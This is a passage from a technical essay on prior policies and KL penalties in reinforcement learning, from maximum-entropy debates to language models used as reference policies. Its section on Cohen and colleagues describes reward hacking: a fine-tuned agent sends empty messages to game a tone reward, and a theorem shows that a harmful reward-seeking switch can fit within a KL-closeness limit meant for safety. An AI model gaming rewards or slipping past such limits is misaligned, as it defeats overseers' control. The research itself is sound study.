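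Jaynes proposed maximising entropy over paths, a rule physicists call *maximum caliber*. He had already maximised entropy over whole sequences of trials in his 1968 paper. Using only the expected number of successes, he obtained a series of independent trials, and when he added how often each outcome followed each other outcome, he obtained a Markov chain, in which each outcome depends on the one before. A designer who knows that good routes rarely change direction could use such a chain as the prior. If the best move in a four-move gridworld repeats the previous one 70 per cent of the time, the prior gives 0.7 to repeating it and 0.1 to each other move. The agent's state must then include its previous move.

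Treating all moves at each step as equally likely gives the same policy as treating all paths as equally likely when the agent always has the same number of moves and every episode has the same length. If the agent can walk in circles indefinitely, there are infinitely many paths, and they cannot all be equally likely unless the designer limits episode length.

Random transitions add another difficulty, because the agent doesn't control every step of the path. Suppose it can choose between a safe move and a gamble. The safe move leads to a choice among three endings. After the gamble, a coin toss leads either to a single ending or to a choice among nine. Ten of the 13 paths go through the gamble, but making all 13 equally likely would require the coin to lead to the choice among nine 90% of the time.

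Brian Ziebart and colleagues solved this problem in 2010 with *causal entropy*. It adds up the entropy of each action given what the agent has observed so far, and leaves out the randomness of the environment. The calculation works backwards from the end. With no rewards, the value of a state is

V(s) = log Σ exp( average of V over the next states ),

where the sum runs over actions, and the agent takes each action with probability proportional to its term. The safe move has a term of 3. The gamble's two outcomes have values of 0 and log 9, which average to log 3, so its term is also 3.

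| Quantity to maximise | Probability of the gamble |
|---|---|
| Entropy over paths, with the coin free to change | 10/13 |
| Entropy over paths, with a fair coin | 2/3 |
| Causal entropy | 1/2 |

In the middle row the coin is fair, but its randomness still counts towards the total, so the agent prefers the gamble just because the result is unpredictable. Causal entropy removes that incentive and is usually the better choice for a path-based prior, since the designer is setting probabilities for the agent's actions, not for the coin.

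The difference between steps and paths also limits the earlier equivalence between a uniform prior and an entropy bonus. The two differ by the logarithm of the number of available actions, so they are equivalent only if that number never changes. With no other reward, an agent with an entropy bonus gives each path in the three-path tree a probability of 1/3, while an agent penalised for deviating from the uniform step prior gives them 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A hard mask changes the number of available actions from state to state, so an agent with an entropy bonus prefers states with fewer masked actions, all else being equal. It can earn up to 0.29/β more per step in a state with four available actions than in a state with three.

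### Learning an average

Another kind of objection concerns how the probabilities change when the designer learns something new. Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony raised it in 1971 about the energy levels of a physical system, but three actions with harm scores of 0, 1 and 2 are enough to show the problem. A designer who knows nothing else gives each action a probability of 1/3. Suppose a study is about to report the average harm score of the best actions in similar tasks. If the average is 0.5, maximum entropy gives the actions probabilities of 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116, and an average of 1.5 reverses their order. The middle action's probability falls to 0.268 in both cases, and no reported average can raise it above 1/3.

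By the rules of probability, the designer's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities that the possible reports would produce. The initial 1/3 was therefore too high, unless the designer was already certain that the report would be exactly 1.

Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, replied that "the average is 1" and "I have no reason to prefer any value" lead to the same distribution because they mean the same thing. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, answered that this assumes the principle under dispute, since the first statement is positive information and the second is a lack of it. Friedman also considered evidence that places the average within a range. Maximum entropy then gives the uniform distribution if the range includes that distribution's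 average, and otherwise gives the answer for the nearest end of the range, so the middle probability still never rises above its uniform value. Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, rejected another defence, by the physicist Arthur Hobson.

Teddy Seidenfeld's *Entropy and Uncertainty* (1986) shows that maximum entropy agrees with conditioning, the standard Bayesian way of learning, when the starting distribution is uniform and the new information only rules possibilities out. The two can disagree when the new information is an average. The paper also shows that the maximum-entropy answer can change with the list of possibilities, even when every version of the list satisfies the constraints, as in the example of the three left commands.

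Friedman's argument seems to me a sound objection to treating maximum entropy as a complete theory of belief, but it matters less for a prior policy.

The designer fixes the policy before learning starts and can apply all the constraints at once, so nothing has to be revised. The minimax argument doesn't require the probabilities to average out either, because a designer with a new constraint faces a different worst case. The numerical effect is also small, since lowering the middle action's probability from 1/3 to 0.268 reduces its log-prior reward by 0.22/β.

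### Judy Benjamin

*A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (van Fraassen, 1981) gives another counterexample, using a character from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin is lost during war games. She could be in friendly Blue territory or enemy Red territory, each divided into a headquarters area and a second area. She gives each of the four areas a probability of 1/4. An officer then tells her by radio that he doesn't know whether she is in Red territory, but that if she is, the probability that she is in its headquarters area is 3/4.

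The distribution that satisfies this condition with the smallest KL divergence from her old one gives 0.351 to the Red headquarters area, 0.117 to the other Red area and 0.532 to Blue territory. Her probability of being in Blue territory has risen from 0.5, although the officer told her nothing about whether she was there. If he had said 7/8 instead of 3/4, it would have risen to 0.58.

P. M. Williams, who had defended the rule, pointed out that as the officer's figure approaches 1, Judy becomes certain that she is not in the second Red area. Conditioning on that fact gives Blue territory a probability of 2/3. The KL rule approaches the same number, so the probability of Blue has to rise at some point as the officer's figure increases. In a note added before publication, Van Fraassen accepted this as a possible start to the justification he had found missing.

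*A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* (2011) argues that Jeffrey's rule, an extension of conditioning to uncertain evidence, can solve the case after all, and keeps the probability of Blue at 1/2. *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014) instead concludes that an intuitive treatment of the story supports maximum entropy. *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin* (McCutcheon, 2019) reports that the philosopher Anubav Vasudevan reads the KL rule as a form of "epistemic charity", in which Judy assumes that the officer's report leaves out nothing relevant.

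For a prior policy, raising the probabilities of east and west reduces the expected information needed to specify the best move in the worst case. Suppose the designer of the four-move cell learns only that if the best move is north or south, it is south three times out of four. The KL rule gives north 0.117, south 0.351, and east and west 0.266 each. Specifying the best move then takes an average of 1.323 nats, whether that move lies on the north–south line or the east–west line. Keeping east and west at 0.25 each would make the averages 1.255 and 1.386 nats. The new fact reduces the information needed to specify a move between north and south, and shifting a little probability to east and west balances the two averages. The shift changes the log-prior reward of east by only 0.06/β, so a designer who would rather keep east and west at 0.25 loses little by using the KL rule.

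Vasudevan's condition is more important. A designer who receives rules from several experts needs to know whether an expert left something out because it was irrelevant or because nobody asked about it.

### Other entropies

In *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, Uffink (1997) found errors or unreasonably strong assumptions in the proofs that entropy is the only suitable quantity to maximise. A larger family, the Rényi entropies, also satisfies the part of the axioms he considers reasonable. *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference* (2018) likewise finds that Shore and Johnson's axioms permit a one-parameter class of entropies.

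The crucial assumption is system independence. In its strong form, it requires a designer who has separate information about two systems to treat them as independent, even though they may be connected in a way the designer doesn't know about. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) argues that real systems with strong correlations often violate the assumption, and recommends the wider family for them. Oikonomou and Bagci (2019), in *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data and incorrect updating*, object that Rényi entropy breaks both the system and the subset independence axioms and so introduces biases that the data don't support.

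The Rényi entropy of order α is log(Σ ρ(a)^α)/(1−α). It approaches Shannon's entropy as α approaches 1. Maximising the order-2 entropy minimises the sum of squared probabilities, which is the rule that excluded the worst action in the earlier example with harm scores of 0, 0, 1 and 3. Here are three policies from this family, each with an average harm of 0.2.

| Order | Harm 0 | Harm 0 | Harm 1 | Harm 3 |
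|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.113 | 0.029 |
| 1 (Shannon) | 0.418 | 0.418 | 0.146 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0 |

Moving from order 1 to order 1/2 only lowers the break-even advantage of the worst action over a harmless one from about 3.1/β to 2.7/β. Orders above 1 are riskier because they can turn a limit on average harm into a hard mask.

A designer can choose among these without settling the dispute over the axioms. For a KL penalty, the minimax argument leads to Shannon's entropy without assuming that separate systems are independent.

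### Observed averages

The most practically important objection is about where the constraints come from. The principle takes constraints on probabilities as its input, but people usually have data. In *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, Uffink (1996) examines the usual rule for turning data into constraints, which sets the expected value of a quantity equal to its observed average. He finds Jaynes's argument for this rule unsatisfactory and shows that other ways of constructing constraints from the same data lead to very different probabilities. He adds that whether maximum entropy conflicts with conditioning depends crucially on the choice of rule.

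Suppose the designer of the cell watches 50 steps and never sees a cart, so waiting at the wall is not the best move on any of them. The observed frequency is 0, and the usual rule turns it into a hard mask on north. But even if waiting were best on 5.8 per cent of steps, about one in 20 runs of 50 steps would include no such step.

Laplace's rule of succession gives (r+1)/(n+2) after r cases in n trials. Here that is 1/52, or about 0.019, almost the same as the soft prior's 0.02. The rule assumes that all values of the unknown frequency θ are equally likely beforehand. Jaynes derived a different starting distribution for complete ignorance, proportional to 1/(θ(1−θ)), which puts overwhelming weight on a frequency of zero after no cases in 50 trials. He considered Laplace's version appropriate for someone who already knows that both results are physically possible. A designer who has heard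 about the carts knows that waiting can be the best move, and so has a reason to use 1/52 instead of zero.

Porta Mana (2017), in *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus*, treats the usual maximum-entropy rule as an approximation within ordinary probability theory. Fifty observations of a rare event are probably too few for the approximation to be reliable. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2005), an earlier paper with the same title as the one on correlated systems, keeps the uncertainty about the average in the calculation. Jaynes had dismissed that approach as ad hoc, but the 2005 paper argues that the laws of probability require it and that treating measured averages as exact is untenable. For a prior policy, treating an average as exact is most serious when the average is zero, because it creates a hard mask.

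### Putting a number on "usually harmful"

Often the designer has no data, only the judgement that an action is usually harmful. Jaynes excluded such information from the method because it isn't testable, but he allowed that someone might find a principle for using it. Until someone does, the designer has to choose both a number and the kind of statement to put it in.

If "usually harmful" means that walking into the wall is harmful on 98 per cent of steps, north is the best move on at most 2 per cent of steps, and maximum entropy gives it a probability of 0.02. If "usually" means 70 per cent, north is best on at most 30 per cent of steps, which is above the uniform probability of 0.25, so the prior stays uniform. If the phrase means that north is half as likely to be best as each of the other moves, north gets 1/7, or 0.143. All three interpretations are reasonable, and maximising entropy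 cannot determine which one the designer meant.

A designer can choose the probability of north by its consequences. If the agent explores with the prior, a designer who will wait an average of 50 visits for the agent to first try north can set the probability to 0.02. A designer who wants north to become as likely as south once it is better by 1 can solve for the probability, which is 0.043 at β = 2 and 0.002 at β = 5. The answer depends on β and on how much delay or lost reward the designer will accept, neither of which is knowledge about the wall.

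## Priors learned from tasks, demonstrations and text

A designer who cannot quantify "usually harmful" can use a program to estimate the prior policy from data. The data may be the agent's own behaviour, the behaviour of people or of agents that solved earlier tasks, or the text used to train a language model. But how often an action appears in the data depends partly on who produced the data and what they were trying to do, so a learned prior can contain their habits as well as knowledge.

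### Hiding part of the state

Training the prior ρ alongside the policy π to maximise reward minus the information cost is the simplest approach, but it fails when ρ has access to everything the agent knows. The prior appears only in the information cost, which is zero when ρ equals π. The best such prior is therefore the agent's own policy, as Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, and the penalty then has no effect.

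In *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues solve this by hiding information from the prior. Let x_t be everything the agent has observed by step t, and let x_t^D be the part that the prior also receives. The program then chooses π and ρ to maximise the expected value of

Σ γ^t · [ r_t − (1/β) · KL( π(·|x_t), ρ(·|x_t^D) ) ].

For a fixed policy π, the best prior is the average of π over the information hidden from the prior, weighted by the probability of that information given x_t^D. In practice, the prior is a network trained to predict the agent's actions from x_t^D alone.

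Suppose the agent crosses the four-move cell in many tasks, with the goal to the east in 70 per cent of them and to the west in the rest. A trained agent that knows the goal always moves towards it. The best prior that doesn't depend on the goal gives east 0.7 and west 0.3. The policy's KL divergence from this prior averages 0.611 nats, compared with 1.386 from a uniform prior. The 0.611 is the *mutual information* between goal and move, which is how much knowing the goal reduces uncertainty about the move.

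This prior also gives north a probability of zero, so it is a hard mask, as in the earlier case of the designer who saw no cart in 50 steps.

If the prior also receives the agent's past moves, it can learn to repeat them. In the five-cell corridor where the best move is either always left or always right, an agent following such a prior would do as well as an agent that first picks one of the two tasks.

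Galashov and colleagues tested learned priors on DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional mazes and arenas, with a list of 648 actions. Their simplest prior received no input, so it was the same distribution in every state. It learned to give moving forward a total probability of about 70 per cent and moving backward about 10 per cent, which favours forward by log(7)/β, or 1.95/β. Agents with this prior did better than agents with a uniform one, as did agents with two more elaborate learned priors. The gain disappeared when the researchers went back to a short, hand-picked list of actions, which already contained more ways to move forward than backward. The learned prior apparently added little to what the designers had already built into that list.

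It had also learned a tendency to turn right, which Galashov and colleagues suggest helps the agent follow walls through an unfamiliar maze instead of walking in circles. Always turning left should work equally well if the mazes don't favor either direction, so the useful knowledge about mazes is to turn consistently, and the choice of right is a habit of this agent.

The designer determines which habits a prior can learn by choosing which information to hide from it. In one task used by Tirumala and colleagues, a simulated four-legged robot had to push a box to one target and then walk to another. It received a reward of 10 for each part and a bonus of 50 for completing both. Most agents learned to walk to the target and never discovered the reward for moving the box. Agents learned fastest with a prior that received the robot's joint positions and the location of the box, but not the targets.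 On its own, this prior produced movements that pushed the box around. A prior that received only the joint positions produced aimless walking, and one that received the targets' locations instead of the box's made the robot walk towards them.

In three further tasks, even a prior with full information helped somewhat, though priors with partial information did better. This is consistent with the argument about copying, because a prior that is still learning lags behind the agent and so penalises sudden changes. The gains in both papers came mainly on tasks with rare rewards and complicated bodies. Galashov and colleagues found little or no benefit when the reward guided every step or the body was simple.

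### The agent's average behaviour

Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx (2019), in *Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization*, combined a prior that receives no information with the soft updates of G-learning. After each step, the program moves the prior slightly towards the current policy:

ρ(a) ← (1−α)·ρ(a) + α·π(a|s).

If the policy π stopped changing, ρ would settle at the average of π over the states the agent visits. The average information cost would then equal the mutual information between states and actions, so the agent would incur a penalty for making its actions depend on the state, but not for preferring some actions overall.

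Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019), in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, prove that the best prior that ignores the state is the policy's weighted average over states. They also show that, when the value estimates and the state weights are fixed, the best prior and policy can be found together by alternating between averaging the policy to get a new prior and recomputing the policy from that prior. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the number of rounds. The starting policy must give every action a positive probability, because an action that starts at zero would stay at zero. They left open whether the method converges when the values also change.

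Grau-Moya and colleagues compared three agents on 19 Atari games. The table gives their scores as percentages, where 0 is the score of random play and 100 is the score of a human player.

| | Deep Q-learning | Soft updates, uniform prior | Soft updates, learned prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 356 | 389 | 413 |
| Mean score without Boxing | 255 | 284 | 306 |
| Games with the best score | 3 | 5 | 11 |

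All three agents scored above 2,000 on Boxing, which inflates the means but does not explain the ranking. These figures use each agent's best moment during training, a measure that Grau-Moya and colleagues call not very robust. By the median score after 50 million steps, the learned prior led the uniform prior by about 30 per cent and deep Q-learning by about 50 per cent. On Alien, though, the learned prior scored 40, compared with 102 for deep Q-learning.

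In eight games, the agent with the uniform prior also explored by drawing actions from a learned average. This helped slightly but did not close the gap. The benefit therefore came mostly from the prior's effect on the value estimates, not from better exploration.

An average over states measures how often the agent uses an action, not how much the action matters. Suppose east is the right move on half of all steps and waiting at the wall is right on one step in a thousand. Once the prior matches those frequencies, the value of waiting must exceed that of east by log(500)/β, or about 6.2/β, for the two to be equally likely, even in the one cell where waiting is needed. Grau-Moya and colleagues tested their agent in an 8×8 gridworld where it had to go left exactly once, and it did about as well as its competitors. They warn that it could still fail if such an action brought a penalty everywhere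 else, because the agent might stop trying it. They suggest mixing in some uniform exploration.

MI-SARSA, an algorithm in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), keeps a similar running average but updates it with the action the agent took. It subtracts the information cost from the reward and leaves the prior out of the formula for choosing actions. Lucky early rewards from one action therefore affect later choices only through the value estimates.

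### Actions that were bad in earlier tasks

Other methods identify actions to avoid. In *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019) start from the action values of several solved tasks that share the same world but have different rewards. For each state and action, they calculate how far the action's value falls short of the best action's value in each task, as a fraction of the best value. They multiply the average shortfall by a measure of how evenly it is spread over the tasks. If the product exceeds a threshold, they classify the action as consistently undesirable in that state.

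The program then infers the rewards behind these actions from the old action values and uses them to train a new table, Q_P. When the agent explores a new task and proposes an action whose Q_P is below the average for that state, the program rejects the action with fixed probability p and draws random replacements until one is at least average. This works like a hard mask that is sometimes switched off, and it affects only exploration.

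The benefit depends on the *correctness* C of the prior, the share of unsafe actions that it identifies as unsafe. With n actions, of which U are unsafe, Karimpanal and colleagues show that the override multiplies the probability of an unsafe exploratory action by

1 − p·(nC − U)/(n − U).

With four actions, one of them unsafe, and p = 0.95, a fully correct prior reduces unsafe exploration to 5 per cent of its former level, and a prior with C = 0.5 reduces it to 68 per cent. At C = 0.25 the override makes no difference, and below that it makes unsafe actions more common, because the program is ruling out safe ones. The formula assumes that the prior rejects as many actions as are unsafe. "Unsafe" has a weak meaning here, since it covers any action with a below-average Q_P.

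In a 21×24 gridworld with four earlier goals, most of the actions the method identified were collisions with obstacles. Agents that used the prior on a fifth goal hit fewer obstacles and earned more reward from the start than agents without it. They also stepped into water less often in a second gridworld. The third test had continuous actions, 12 hazards and only three runs per method. The prior improved both reward and safety, but a method with direct access to the safety violations was much safer, although it learned poorly.

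Walls stay put when the goal moves, so a collision is still bad in the next task. The method can also learn patterns that hold only in the earlier tasks. If all four earlier goals had been in the east, moving west would have looked bad in every task. The test of consistency is also weak. An action with a shortfall of 100 per cent in two of four tasks, and none in the other two, scores 0.46, above the threshold of 0.35 that Karimpanal and colleagues used in the first gridworld. The action would count as consistently undesirable even though it is the best choice in half of the tasks.

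The researchers also changed the gridworld after learning the prior. When they added or removed obstacles, the old prior was a useful starting point for learning a new one. When they moved most obstacles two squares up and to the right, starting from the old prior was slightly worse than starting from scratch.

### Demonstrations and planners

Demonstrations can supply a prior before the agent has solved any task. In *Leveraging Demonstrations with Latent Space Priors* (2022), Gehring, Gopinath and colleagues used 20 minutes of motion capture of people walking, turning, running and jumping. They trained one network to carry out short movements on a simulated humanoid robot and another to predict which movement is likely to come next. The second network served as the prior for new tasks such as climbing stairs or crossing gaps.

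The recordings show how people move but contain nothing about the rewards of the new tasks. Gehring and colleagues therefore expected the prior to help most at the start, and reduced its influence to zero during training. In one version, the agent sometimes followed the prior for a few steps at a time, and the chance of doing so fell from 10 per cent to zero over 10 million steps. In another, they penalised departures from the prior and phased out the penalty. Both versions sped up learning. Phasing out the prior also limits the harm if it is overconfident in states its demonstrations don't cover, the problem Rudner and colleagues identified.

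A planner can also compute the prior. In *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026), the planner tries many action sequences in a learned model of the world and gives more weight to those with higher predicted rewards. The resulting distribution over actions becomes the prior for a policy, which in turn suggests sequences to the planner. A penalty keeps the policy close to the prior. Earlier methods used either no penalty, so the prior had no effect on the policy, or one so strong that the policy copied the prior. Intermediate penalties led to faster learning and higher rewards, and to success on some tasks where both extremes failed. The prior improves as the model does, but errors in the model also make the prior worse.

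### A language model as the prior

A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next token, a word or part of a word, from a probability distribution. It is therefore a policy, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Developers often fine-tune these models by reinforcement learning and penalise departures from the starting model, which makes the starting model the prior policy. Its probabilities reflect what people tend to write, including their errors and favourite phrases.

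In 2022, developers mainly used this method to train models on human preferences, and few could say why the penalty was there. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) offered an explanation in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Without the penalty, the best policy always writes the text with the highest reward, so the model loses its variety even if the reward is perfect. With the penalty, the best policy is the familiar ρ(x)·exp(βr(x))/Z, where x is a whole text and r(x) is its reward. They interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the starting model ρ as the prior and the reward as evidence.

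Suppose the starting model gives three replies probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward is 0 for the first and 1 for the other two. At β = 2, the best policy gives them probabilities of 0.17, 0.62 and 0.21. The second reply is still three times as likely as the third, because the best policy keeps the starting model's ratios between replies with equal rewards.

The usual objection to this Bayesian reading is that it mistakes lucky outcomes for the result of good choices. This does not apply to a single reply, because adding a given token to a text always produces the same next text. But developers choose β, which sets how strongly reward counts as evidence, whereas in Bayesian inference the strength of the evidence is fixed. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that their account gave little guidance on how to choose such settings.

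### Keeping, dropping or resetting the penalty

Much recent training rewards results that a program can check, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem. According to *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Taricco, 2026), this training can quickly concentrate a model's probability on a few rewarded lines of reasoning. Accuracy may rise in the short term while the answers become less varied and the model's confidence less reliable.

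Developers disagree about whether the penalty helps. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) left it out of *DAPO*, a method for training models to reason at length, arguing that such models have to move far from their starting point anyway. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) kept the penalty but periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained model, because the penalty would otherwise eventually dominate and stall learning.

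Resetting the reference to the trained policy and training again on the same rewards has the same effect as doubling β. Training to completion once gives the best policy, which is proportional to ρ·exp(βr), and doing so again after the reset gives one proportional to ρ·exp(2βr). In Bayesian terms, this counts the same evidence twice. As a training schedule, it is another way to raise β, and it keeps each round close to a policy that already works.

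Researchers also disagree about whether training can produce answers that the starting model almost never gives. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that trained models solved more problems than their starting models when each had one attempt per problem, but fewer when each had many. *ProRL* reported that longer training with resets could reverse the second result, and that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed in every attempt.

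Finding the right answer is probably a bigger obstacle than the penalty. If the starting model gives a right answer with probability one in a million, a policy that always gives that answer diverges from the starting model by 13.8 nats, which is small for a long text. But a training run that samples 16 answers on each of 1,000 visits to the problem has only a 1.6 per cent chance of ever producing the right one, with or without a penalty. Practice on easier problems can raise that chance, because the model uses the same parameters for all problems. The results of Yue and colleagues therefore describe particular training runs and do not establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can reach.

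### Staying close to a predictive model

Developers also use the penalty for safety, hoping that a model close to human text will not do anything people would not do. Cohen and colleagues' theorem on imitators casts doubt on this hope, which they also tested on a language model.

In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the language model Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent earned a reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. Mixtral was also the reference policy. A constant penalty per token was hard to tune because it either stopped the agent from learning or became negligible once the agent found a rewarding strategy. Cohen and colleagues instead limited the total KL divergence over each 256-token conversation to 10 or 20 nats.

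When limited to 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, which the program that rated tone gave a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used much of its 20 nats on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral also predicted empty messages, so continuing used almost none. Another language model, GPT-3.5, rated the original Mixtral's teaching better than this agent's in 89 per cent of comparisons, and better than that of the agent limited to 10 nats in 85 per cent.

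The theorem has the same structure, with a one-time divergence when the agent switches to reward-seeking after an unprecedented event. If describing the switch takes 100 extra bits of code, an ideal predictor gives it a weight of about 2^(−100), and switching adds at most about 69 nats of KL divergence over the rest of the agent's life. An allowance of 0.01 nats per step would cover that in about 7,000 steps.

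Cohen and colleagues concede that their theorem concerns an idealised predictor that no computer can run, and that the experiment tests only part of the argument. Silence was easy for Mixtral to continue because it is repetitive, not because it earned a high reward, so the experiment does not show that the most rewarding strategies are generally simple. The theorem also establishes only that a harmful policy exists within the limit, and an agent that learns by trial and error may never find it. This is less reassuring for agents that can plan than for weak agents. A tighter limit would block the switch, but it would also block useful improvements.

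The argument does not favour other measures of closeness either. Cohen and colleagues prove that limiting the total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences in probability, is worse. Under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward, even if the reference policy perfectly copies a trusted person.

Their own remedy changes the prior. Suppose three plausible models of a person assign probabilities of 0, 0.001 and 0.002 to pressing a dangerous button. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages them, and the agent can exploit the result. A *pessimistic* imitator takes the lowest value for each action, here 0, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true model is among the plausible ones, an agent that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the person. This rule fits the advice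 to encode "nothing more" than is known, because an action keeps only the probability that every plausible model supports. But if the models disagree about everything, the imitator can only ask for help.

### Language models that advise other agents

A language model can also supply ρ for an agent that does not write text. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) gave a kitchen robot a list of skills with short descriptions. Each skill's score was the language model's probability that its description came next in carrying out a request, multiplied by a learned estimate of the chance that the skill would succeed from the robot's current state. The robot used the skill with the highest score. This score is ρ·exp(βQ) with β = 1 and the logarithm of the chance of success in place of Q.

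*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model as the action prior in Q-learning and other methods. The paper reports that this prior cut the number of samples needed by more than 90 per cent in some tests on recorded data. A language model can also give its advice as a program, as in Kadkol and Wong's key-and-door experiments. A designer can also give a language model a mask in words, as in the chess experiments.

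The probability a language model gives to a description of an action depends on the wording as well as the action. "Wait" and "remain stationary" may refer to the same command, but the model will usually give the more common phrase a higher probability. This is another case of the problem of actions with several names, but here the preference comes from English usage. A designer can reduce this preference by dividing each phrase's probability by the probability the model gives that phrase without a description of the situation.

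That correction does not remove the effect of what people choose to write about. Instructions for reaching a goal usually mention walking around a wall and seldom mention standing beside it until a cart has passed. A language model's prior for the four-move cell would therefore probably assign north a low probability, as the designer's soft prior did. That probability would partly reflect how often people write about waiting, and nobody could tell how much from the number alone.
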